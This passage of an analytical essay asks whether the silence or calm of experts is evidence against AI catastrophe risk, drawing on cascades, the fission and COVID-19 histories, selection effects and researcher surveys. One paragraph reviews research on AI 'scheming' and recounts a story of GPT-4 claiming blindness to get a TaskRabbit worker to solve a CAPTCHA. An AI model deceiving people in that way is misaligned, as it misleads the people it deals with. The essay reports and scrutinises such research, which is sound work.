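Person 3 has good evidence of danger but sensibly ignores it, because the first two people's calm choices imply two pieces of evidence against it. Everyone later is in the same position, so no choice after the first two reveals any new evidence. The hundredth person sees 99 calm people whose choices reveal only two pieces of evidence.

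The first two people are both misled with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, and both get it right with probability 4/9. Otherwise their evidence cancels out and the next two people start afresh. The crowd therefore ends up calm one time in five when the danger is real, and four times in five when there is no danger. The likelihood ratio of the crowd's calm is 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25, the same as if two people had independently concluded that there was no danger. If all 100 people had voted on their own evidence alone, the majority would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times.

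Banerjee's example was a choice between two restaurants, A and B. What everyone already knows slightly favours A, but 99 of 100 diners have private evidence that B is better. If the one diner whose evidence favours A chooses first, all 100 may end up eating there.

A cascade can happen without anyone being embarrassed or dishonest. Person 3 notices something worrying, decides it is probably nothing, and so never reports it. This makes cascades harder to detect than pluralistic ignorance. On a confidential questionnaire, the students in the smoky room would say they were uneasy, but person 3 would sincerely deny being worried. To find out what went wrong, someone would have to ask what evidence person 3 had seen.

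Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani and his colleagues stressed, because so little evidence supports them. In the example above, a single person whose evidence of danger was more than 80% reliable would raise the alarm, and later people would know that this person had a strong reason. A cascade therefore better explains why researchers ignored AI risk in 2012 than why some remain calm in 2026, after well-known scientists have publicly disagreed with them for years.

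### Nuclear fission

Physicists' early views on nuclear energy are a standard example of experts failing to see what was coming. Yudkowsky notes that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine" in 1933. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. But Fermi had noticed the possibility. The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled that Fermi had called a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%, and that Isidor Rabi had objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. An outsider who took Fermi's calm to mean that the danger was negligible would have misread him.

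Once physicists took the bomb seriously, their public silence became a sign that they were working on it in secret. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet lieutenant who had helped discover that uranium atoms can split spontaneously, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign science journals, according to Scientific Russia's short biographical note *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a Soviet bomb.

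Flyorov was right, and his reasoning was sound because he knew how much these scientists had been publishing. Suppose he thought there was a 20% chance of a secret weapons programme, a 90% chance that such a programme would stop publication, and a 5% chance that the articles would stop without one. The silence then had a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05, or 18, and should have raised his estimate to about 82%. A similar inference about AI would require outsiders who used to discuss the danger and then abruptly stopped. Most of the academics and governments in the argument from silence had never said much about it, so their silence is not a warning of this kind.

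The story has also been exaggerated in retellings. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Maslov (1941) had already urged military work on atomic energy the year before, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, based on research that was still openly available. The Soviet leadership seems to have acted because of espionage. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that people had assumed an atomic weapon was impossible in the foreseeable future until secret reports about British and American work suggested otherwise.

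*Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates the end of open publication to late 1940 and the first spy reports to the autumn of 1941. The Soviet government ordered scientists to resume uranium research on 28 September 1942. Even then some experts were unmoved. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, recalled the eminent physicist Pyotr Kapitza telling him that the atomic bomb was a matter for the future and not a weapon of this war.

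Silence can have an innocent explanation even in this case. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books quotes a claim that the lack of an American response to the Soviet discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way, but points out that the Soviet Union's pact with Nazi Germany was a pretty good reason for Americans not to reply.

The fission case gives some support to the argument from silence, which depends on rival states being able to discover closely guarded secrets. One did so within about a year, in the middle of a desperate war, but it did not tell the public. By 1944 Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had all investigated the bomb, and most people first heard of it from the headlines about Hiroshima. A newspaper reader who assumed that governments would speak up if one bomb could destroy a city would have been wrong about all four. The comparison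 with AI is imperfect, since these governments were hiding a weapon that they hoped to use on others. A government that expected an AI system to kill its own citizens would have more reason to speak, unless it also hoped to build the system first.

### COVID-19 in January and February 2020

Karnofsky worried that transformative AI could arrive like a slower, higher-stakes COVID-19 pandemic. Anyone who studied the best information would be able to see the case for expecting something big, but it would be too unfamiliar for institutions to act on. The pandemic is a useful test because infectious disease, unlike the future of AI, already had a large field of experts and an official body whose job was to issue warnings.

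The early evidence was mixed. On 14 January the World Health Organization (WHO) relayed the Chinese authorities' preliminary finding that there was no clear evidence of the virus spreading between people. But by 24 January China had closed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, and doctors had reported in *The Lancet* that six of the first 41 patients admitted to hospital had died. On 30 January the WHO declared an international public health emergency, then its highest level of alarm.

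Many governments stayed calm anyway. On 1 February the American surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told the public that the risk was low for the coronavirus but high for flu. Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, did not warn Americans until 25 February that everyday life might be severely disrupted. The WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, and within days much of Europe and North America had closed its schools.

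At least one leader had noticed the danger much earlier than he let on. On 7 February President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than even severe flu. At a press conference later that month he compared it to ordinary flu. In March he told Woodward that he liked to play the danger down because he did not want to create a panic. The president's public calm was a poor guide to what the American government knew.

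This history also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's explanation. If people mainly needed an official signal to make reacting respectable, the declaration of 30 January should have provided one, yet most governments did little for another month. Many had heard the warning but did not expect the outbreak to reach them. Some institutions, however, reacted almost at once. Taiwan began checking passengers arriving from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and China's own lockdown was about as drastic a sign of alarm as a government can give. The argument from silence relies on at least one independent observer speaking up, and in this case several did, but the people who were wrongly reassured had mostly listened to others.

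The early calm about COVID-19 also ended quickly. Anyone who relied on it in early February 2020 had reason to reconsider by mid-March, when hospitals in northern Italy were full. Governments stayed calm about AI for years, which is too long to blame on slow meetings. But the calm in 2020 ended because people could count patients and deaths while most of the population was still unharmed. There might be no similar warning with AI if the first system capable of mass killing succeeded at its first attempt.

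### Why the cases and explanations prove little about AI

Fission and COVID-19 show that capable people can stay quiet about a real danger, so silence cannot prove that a danger is unreal. But we can't use these cases to estimate how often this happens, since people remember them precisely because the danger was real. A lieutenant who warned his government about a weapon that turned out to be impossible would have been forgotten. Yudkowsky's examples have the same problem. He mentions that in 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. But Yudkowsky also accepts that people had made the same prediction decades earlier, when it was correct.

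Suppose that experts have ignored 1,000 warnings of catastrophe over the past century and that ten of those warnings were right. Someone could write an accurate book about those ten, but a newly ignored warning would still have only a 1% chance of being right. To find the real rate, someone would have to list warnings before knowing how they turned out and then follow all of them. The list would include false alarms such as the swine flu scare of 1976, when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. *Existential risk I don't get it*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites stranger ones, including fears that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies, but those examples are just as selective and give no better idea of the true rate.

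Sceptics can object more generally that explanations of this kind fit any ignored claim, whether true or false. The inventor of a perpetual motion machine can also say that no university department studies his device, that earlier failures gave the subject a bad name, that physicists are afraid of ridicule and that they copy one another. All of this may be true, but it doesn't show that the machine works.

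The sceptics are right about this, and Bayes' rule shows how much the reasons for silence can change an estimate. In the earlier example, four independent institutions each had a 50% chance of sounding the alarm about a real danger, and their silence lowered a 10% estimate to below 1%. Now suppose that disciplinary gaps and fear of ridicule reduce the 50% to 20%, while the chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. Each silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, and all four together lower the estimate only to about 5%. If the institutions were certain to stay silent about a real danger, and almost certain to stay silent about an unreal one, the estimate would remain at about 10%. Explaining the silence can therefore bring an estimate back towards its starting point, but not meaningfully above it. Raising it further would take evidence about AI, or alarm from people who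 would not raise it lightly.

Karnofsky conceded that the discussion of AI risk was too small and insular, but he argued against waiting for a mature field with a consensus like the one on climate change. Anyone who always waits for a consensus, he wrote, is guaranteed to miss the chance to act early on a hugely important problem, and if everyone waited, true ideas could never gain acceptance. That is a good reason to examine the arguments for AI risk before experts agree, but it doesn't make those arguments more likely to be right. Karnofsky also hoped that publicity would draw out critics who had found the idea too silly to answer. Marcus and Pinker have since responded, so the lack of informed criticism is no longer a good excuse for setting the question aside.

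Unlike the inventor's excuses, these explanations can be checked. If embarrassment keeps AI researchers quiet, they should express more worry in a questionnaire than in public. The 2024 survey may fit this prediction. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, which few people would have guessed from researchers' public statements. If researchers are calm because they have never looked into the risk, those who do look into it should tend to become more worried. That is harder to test fairly, because people who choose to spend time on AI risk may have been more inclined to worry from the start.

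## Why the alarm of a close-knit group may be weak evidence

People who have studied the case for AI catastrophe tend to be more worried than people who have not. This may be weak evidence for the case, though members of the concerned group often count it in their favour and complain that sceptics have not engaged with the arguments. Many false beliefs would show the same pattern. For example, most people who finish a long defence of astrology probably believe in astrology, since few others would read to the end.

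### The selection filter

The economist Philip Trammell explained how this happens in an essay quoted at length in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many of the concerned group write. Trammell imagines people who come across an unusual claim, such as that Sikhism is true or that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money. They hear a first round of arguments, and how convincing each person finds it depends on its real strength plus some random error. Those who are unconvinced leave, and the rest go on to a second round, which answers their remaining objections. After several rounds, most of the people still listening are believers, but no one who doubted the earlier arguments has heard the later ones.

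Suppose that 1,000 people start on an argument with five steps, and that each step convinces 70% of those who hear it.

| Step | Hear it | Accept it | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 |
| 5 | 240 | 168 | 72 |

Only 168 of the 1,000 people accept the whole argument. But 240 heard all five steps, and 70% of them accept the argument, so a believer can truthfully say that most people who know the full case agree with it. The 832 sceptics left at different steps, and 70% of the people who heard each step disagreed with the sceptics who rejected it. Trammell calls this an "extremely secure-feeling" position for the believers. Yet if all 1,000 people heard all five steps, about 832 would still reject at least one.

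The example works the same way whether or not the conclusion is true. If a better argument convinced 80% of people at each step, 80% of those who heard the last step would believe it instead of 70%, a difference that would be hard to notice from inside the group. But the number who accepted every step would nearly double, from 168 to 328. The share of starters who accept every step is therefore much more informative about an argument than the share of people who accept the last step after hearing it. Nobody records the first share, because people who lose interest in an argument rarely say so.

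The filter is stronger if some people are generally easier to persuade. Suppose half of the 1,000 accept each step 90% of the time and the other half accept it 50% of the time. The first step still convinces 70% of them. By the end, 311 people believe the conclusion, 295 of them from the easily persuaded half, and about 87% of those who hear the last step accept it. Noosphere89 points out that these 295 might instead be the people able to follow a hard argument. In theoretical physics, for example, a few people are far ahead of everyone else. A small group that has seen something others missed can therefore look the same as one that is wrong because only the easily persuaded remain.

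A weak early step can protect the later ones from criticism by driving sceptics away before they reach them. The commentator 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 quotes, compares this to email fraudsters who say they are from Nigeria, which puts off sceptics who would waste the fraudsters' time later. If the first step in the table convinced only 20% of people, 21 people would be left to object to the last step instead of 72. An abrasive leader has a similar effect, because fewer critics bother to read him. Nobody has to plan this, because belief systems with this shape survive better. For decades the AI argument opened with the claim that machines would one day outthink people, which sounded like science fiction. As a result, few hostile experts examined the later steps. Many more people now accept that claim, so the later steps should attract more critics.

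Leaving early can also be a reasonable choice rather than a lazy one. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on Scott Alexander's old blog, argues that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for nearly everyone nearly all the time, because someone who can't tell a sound argument from a merely clever one is safer ignoring both.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some direct evidence on whether ignorance explains experts' calm. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.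 But selection would produce the same pattern, since people who find a subject silly tend not to learn its vocabulary. The relationship was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

A small experiment in the survey partly avoids the problem, because Field randomly assigned people to read different passages. These were by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on AI risk, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, whose passage was an older warning about technology. A comparison group read a magazine article that didn't discuss existential risk. People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the data were too weak to show that the passages had caused the change.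 If ignorance were the main reason for experts' calm, one might expect a bigger change, though a reading of under five minutes covers far less than the whole case. The experiment was also subject to selection, since 24 of the 111 experts dropped out before the final third of the survey.

### Who looks for the arguments

Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, explains why he distrusts very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He is a forecaster who put the chance at about 10% himself, so he accepts that there is a risk but objects to the group's confidence. He thinks a small, intelligent community has spent a great deal of time producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has spent as much time looking for arguments that it isn't. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which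 Yudkowsky founded, employs people to explain its views. Sempere remarked in the discussion that followed that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" pays anyone to answer them.

One of his fellow forecasters described how this biases the debate. Someone whose first reaction is that AI risk is nonsense will work on something else rather than spend years as a dissident in the field. If a believer presses them for their reasons at a party, their objections will probably sound weak, because they have never needed to develop them. With years of work, they might have made a much stronger case.

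Sempere's other main doubt is about long chains of reasoning that use imprecise concepts. He compares them to the case for a tax on land values. Many people have found that case convincing because nobody can make more land, so the tax seems not to discourage anything useful. But someone has to assess what each plot is worth, and that may introduce inefficiency. The early arguments about AI used similarly imprecise ideas of goals and general intelligence, and the people who made them were imagining machines quite unlike the systems companies train today.

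This doubt adds to Trammell's, because believers can be right to reject each sceptic's objection and still reach a conclusion that is probably false. Suppose that each of the five steps is 70% likely to be true, independently of the others. Any single objection is then probably mistaken, but the conclusion is only 17% likely. Believers usually answer that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe by many routes, not just one chain of events. Three independent routes with a 17% chance each would together give a 43% chance of catastrophe. Sempere thought that people around him accepted this answer too readily, and that a sensible estimate would give some weight to both the single chain and the many routes.

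A member of MIRI's staff wrote the most thorough reply, arguing that people will accept and repeat the arguments for AI risk if they are visibly good, so a large stock of them doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. People had also been arguing about the question for decades by 2023, and uneven effort matters much less in the search for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. The staff member added that AI researchers in general, a much larger group, have strong reasons to say that their own work is safe. The reply also argued that money did not drive MIRI's views, since MIRI began as an attempt to build advanced AI as fast as possible, and its first big donor, Peter Thiel, stopped supporting it when he found it too gloomy.

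The point about visibly good arguments is correct, but it gives the believers' case little support. If informed people would mostly agree with the arguments whether they were good or bad, their agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's view. Marxists and libertarians both tend to feel that they have answered every common objection, as did the people who correctly defended evolution against creationists.

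MIRI's funding history is better evidence, because an organisation that lost a donor over its pessimism was probably not pessimistic to please that donor. It is weaker evidence about people who joined later. The same staff member conceded that by 2023 large funders were worried about AI, which gave people around effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with charity) a financial and social incentive to look worried too. The safest position was that the risk was serious but smaller than MIRI thought.

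Another commenter described starting from the group's arguments, reaching a fairly high probability, and then lowering it to about 5% because of worries like Sempere's. Somebody else asked why so many people settled on 5% and hardly anyone on 0.1%, and suspected that 5% was a stand-in for "can't rule it out". Knowing about the filter and the uneven effort isn't enough to work out how large the discount should be.

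### Missing voices and distrusted voices

A close-knit group can go wrong by failing to hear outsiders or by hearing them and refusing to believe them. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, calls the first an epistemic bubble and the second an echo chamber, and argues that people often confuse them. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Members of an echo chamber have learned to distrust outsiders for being outsiders, and they have to share the beliefs that justify this distrust in order to belong.

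Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Nguyen thinks a bubble bursts when its members get the information they lacked, although *Epistemic bubbles and contextual discordance* argues that this is harder than he supposes. In an echo chamber, the same information may do nothing or even backfire. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the cult and will make them deny that the ghosts exist. Each time an outsider denies it, the leader's prediction comes true and his followers trust him more.

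A bubble can also make its members too confident, even if they don't copy each other. In Nguyen's example, a person who believes in the Paleo diet chooses advisers because they believe in it too. Each adviser may have reached that view alone, but their agreement is still weak evidence because the person would not have chosen anyone who disagreed. Similarly, if an AI safety organisation hires only people who already think the danger is serious, a survey of its staff will find that they think so, even if each was convinced independently.

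The concerned group has many features of a bubble. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable models, started as a project of another research centre, whose founder had worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Many researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where their friends and partners often work in the same office or at AI companies. When David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, one answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

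Recruitment works through the same channels. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how a computer science student might join a reading group, move on to the community's online forums, choose a career to reduce AI risk and end up at a company building language models. Sempere noticed that people who moved to the Bay Area often raised their estimates of the danger. He suspected social pressure, since people are more likely to adopt new beliefs, true or not, when taken out of their usual surroundings, though better arguments they met there could also explain the change.

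These ties can affect the research itself. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reviewed experiments on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers do not want. They work at the British government's AI Security Institute, which has good reason to take the danger seriously. They found that a small set of overlapping authors from a "tight-knit community" had written most of the papers, and that, as far as they could see, none of the main ones had yet been peer reviewed. They also traced how a widely repeated story about the model GPT-4 had become exaggerated. In the story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines, but a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing for the model.

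Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers who had raised chimpanzees almost as their own children were sure that the animals were forming sentences. Herbert Terrace, who began as an enthusiast, reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs. The comparison is partly reassuring about close-knit fields, because an insider found the mistake. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the experiments published by mid-2025 were not rigorous enough to settle whether AI systems scheme, but they do not claim that scheming is unlikely in future systems.

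A critic who calls the group an echo chamber would need to show that its members dismiss outsiders regardless of what the outsiders say. There is a fair amount of evidence that they don't. Trammell's argument appeared on LessWrong, Sempere's essay drew long and mostly courteous replies, and the main funder of AI safety research pays for a magazine that criticises the field's insularity.

But the group does have explanations for experts' calm that could help create an echo chamber, such as embarrassment, old failed forecasts and ignorance of the arguments. Some of these are probably true. However, a newcomer who learns them before meeting any critics has a reason to ignore each one, much as Nguyen's cult members do. Anyone who treats outsiders' calm as a further sign of danger goes beyond ignoring disagreement and counts it as confirmation. A useful check is to ask members of the group which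 outside critic last changed their minds, and about what. Someone who is only in a bubble might need a month of reading before they could give a good answer.

### The charge that doom is good for business

Outsiders can also dismiss warnings in advance, by calling them marketing. Ball argues that technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us cannot understand. On this view, even a warning makes the product look impressive, because it implies that the makers' genius is what makes AI dangerous. Transformer describes a related tactic, "safety-washing", in which a company announces that its models could be catastrophic and then presents itself as the responsible party that must build them first.

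In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) responded to calls for a slowdown from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Lennard declines to guess what the executives really believe, but argues that talk of extinction lets them avoid discussing the harm AI already does. That talk came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The people who profit from the AI boom would probably also profit from investment in AI safety.

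The chronology counts against the claim that the industry invented the danger, because people were discussing it years before there was a chatbot to advertise. Yudkowsky founded MIRI around 2000, and in 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Ball himself mentions, came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded.

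Some of those who warn have also given up their jobs. Ball notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, and that Coxon's resignation set off the alarm of September 2026. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell during that alarm, so if the alarm was meant as a sales pitch, it was failing. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides, which is the opposite of what a firm that profited from fear would do.

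Even so, executives can take up an old and sincere worry because it has become useful. If an executive would warn of catastrophe 60% of the time when the danger was real and 50% of the time when it was not, the warning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. A warning from someone who gives up a good job to make it should usually count for more. But a resignation only shows that the person is sincere. This answers Ball's argument but not Trammell's, since someone can sincerely believe a conclusion because everyone who doubted it left the group years ago. The companies are not a separate source of alarm either, because people who already worried about advanced AI joined DeepMind and OpenAI early on.

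### Two alarms that proved false

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines killed perhaps a few million people in that decade, and food production per person kept rising over the following decades as the world's population doubled.

The people who stayed calm had reasons that a reader could have checked at the time. The economist Ester Boserup had argued in 1965 that growing populations push farmers into more productive methods. Demographers had long observed that birth rates fall as countries grow richer. Indian farmers were already growing new varieties of wheat, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Norman Borlaug, who bred the wheat, was himself alarmed and warned in his Nobel lecture that the success was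 temporary, but his work was still one of the best reasons to doubt Ehrlich's forecast.

Foundations and governments were also alarmed about population, though. In a single year spanning 1976 and 1977, India carried out more than eight million sterilisations, many of them under coercion. The case is therefore a poor example of a small group misleading itself, and it shows that alarm among governments doesn't prove a danger is real.

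The scare over self-replicating nanotechnology is closer to the AI case. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If the copying ran out of control, they might consume the living world and leave what became known as grey goo. The idea spread in the futurist circles from which MIRI later emerged. It reached a much larger public in 2000 through the Bill Joy essay that Field gave to some of the experts.

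Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, objected that the machines' fingers would be too fat and sticky to put single atoms in place. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already build things with molecular machinery. Their exchange did not settle whether the machines were possible. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering gave a simpler reason for calm. They had found no evidence for such machines in the scientific literature and no interest from industry in developing them.

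Sceptics about AI cannot use that reason, because some of the world's richest companies are trying to build the systems that the concerned group fears. The lesson of *The Population Bomb* applies better to AI. Ehrlich underestimated how people would respond to a danger they could see coming, and AI developers may likewise improve their safeguards as the systems' faults become obvious. This is less reassuring if the first serious failure is also the worst. Two false alarms, picked because they were false, are no better evidence of how often alarms are right than fission and COVID-19 were.

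### Reading the critics instead of counting them

In both cases the calm side's reasons were much better evidence than its numbers. Raemon, a LessWrong commenter, makes a similar point against Trammell, whose argument considers who believes what but not what they wrote. Raemon was slow to accept the case for AI risk, partly from a fear that clever people could argue anyone into it. Over four years, reading replies by critics such as the economist Robin Hanson helped persuade Raemon, because the critics did not seem to understand or address the main points. Counting how many people disagreed could not have revealed that. Raemon has since found critics who do address most of those points, and thinks that some offer useful ways to reframe the problem but that none has shown the risk is small.

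Noosphere89 accepts that bad criticism of an argument is some evidence for it, but thinks strong selection effects make that evidence very limited. Such effects would lead to bad criticism, because the people who might have written the best replies to the argument's later steps would have given up before reaching them. It is also hard to decide what the main points are. Raemon did so while becoming persuaded, but a sceptic who thinks the argument fails at its first step will not see why a critic should have to discuss the fourth.

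A reader can reduce this difficulty by taking one disputed step at a time. Marcus, for example, says that nobody has explained convincingly how a superintelligent system would kill everyone. A reader can compare his review with the relevant chapters of Yudkowsky and Soares and decide whether they meet his objection, without first settling which side has the better experts. Reading is not enough to find out what informed people would think if none of them left early. Someone would have to choose capable people before knowing their views, pay them to work through the whole case and the best replies to it, and record how many changed their minds.

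## What AI researchers and forecasters say when asked

In October 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal to take a survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of about 18,500 people with working email addresses, 2,778 replied, making it the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that the median respondent saw a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad. People sometimes call this the 2024 survey because the preprint appeared that January, but the responses were collected less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

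The value of these answers as evidence about AI depends on how respondents understood the questions, who chose to reply, and how much they had thought about the subject.

### The questions and the answers

Grace and her colleagues asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question, which differed in the stated cause or deadline.

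| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Nearly all respondents also divided 100 points among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

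The answers in the table are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a disaster, so a disaster from loss of control can't be more probable than an AI disaster of any kind. Yet the people asked about control gave higher answers. The questions were assigned at random, so the groups should have held similar views, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference in means. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The difference between an answer of 5% and one of 10% should therefore carry little weight.

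None of these questions is directly about large numbers of deaths. The survey's closest question was about how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. But a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the answers don't show which reason respondents had in mind.

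Even so, about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A professor who tells a journalist that AI will be good for the world may well hold both views, so reporting only that answer can make the professor seem less worried than they are.

### Who chose to reply

Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and some critics think the worried were more likely to do so. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several of these critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to answer because many seemed to him to be written from the perspective of people who expect doom. To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that machines better than people at every task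 would one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Critics also pointed out that the survey's organisers had received money from funders linked to effective altruism.

If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 47% in the table would correspond to about 31% of all the researchers contacted. If they were three times as likely, the share would be about 23%. The median would fall below 5% in either case, but a large minority of the field would still put the risk at 10% or more.

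Grace replied to the critics in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey. The invitation did not mention risk, so most people had to open the survey to learn that it covered extinction. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and about 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. They had no strong worry to draw them to the survey, yet their median was also 5%.

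This is a good answer to the charge that worried people produced the result, though it can't rule out that some sceptics, like Dietterich, stayed away. It also weakens the 5% as evidence about AI, because people who can't remember thinking about a danger haven't detected it, however many of them there are. Grace herself says that the forecasts are rough and mainly useful for refuting the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. The survey does refute that belief, but it gives much less reason to raise an estimate of the danger that rests on other evidence.

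Other teams have found less concern, but still a good deal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare their results with several earlier surveys in the journal version of the same paper, published in October 2025. In 2019, 524 researchers from two of the same conferences gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2%. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That question addresses mass death more directly than any of Grace's, but respondents judged only whether the catastrophe was plausible, and just 5% of the target population answered.

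Grace repeated her survey in 2024. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, she replied that the results should be out soon, and AI Impacts still listed them as coming soon that October. The survey of 1,580 researchers that Scott Alexander cited in 2026 appears to be this one, since its question about extinction or loss of power was worded nearly the same way. If so, the share of researchers who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance went from between 41% and 51% to just over half, a small change or none. Both surveys were too early to capture reactions to the events of 2026.

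### The distance between the two groups

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Among the 59 people who allowed publication, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer among these 59 was 5%, the same as the median for AI researchers in 2023.

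The concerned group's median estimate is five times the researchers', but its mean is only about twice as high, because plenty of researchers also gave large figures. The comparison is rough because the summit's question covered every cause of extinction, including nuclear war, and the surveys were separated by more than two years of rapid progress. The summit's organisers also chose whom to invite, and one person who commented on the results complained of an echo chamber, since attendees had received memos by central figures in the community. One would expect a high median from people who have been through a selection process and then made the danger their career.

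The researchers and the leaders also disagree less than their public quarrel suggests. Step 4 of the argument from silence concludes that AI is probably not going to kill large numbers of people. Most researchers would accept that, and so would many of the leaders, since even a 25% chance of disaster means it probably won't happen. Some of that 25% covers outcomes in which everyone survives, and one attendee put extinction itself below 10%. The two groups mostly disagree about whether the chance of disaster is one in twenty or one in four, and an argument that shows only that disaster is improbable can't settle that.

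### Why the least worried know the least about the arguments

In a 2025 survey that included short reading passages, Severin Field tried to find out why experts disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and about 10% answered. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample.

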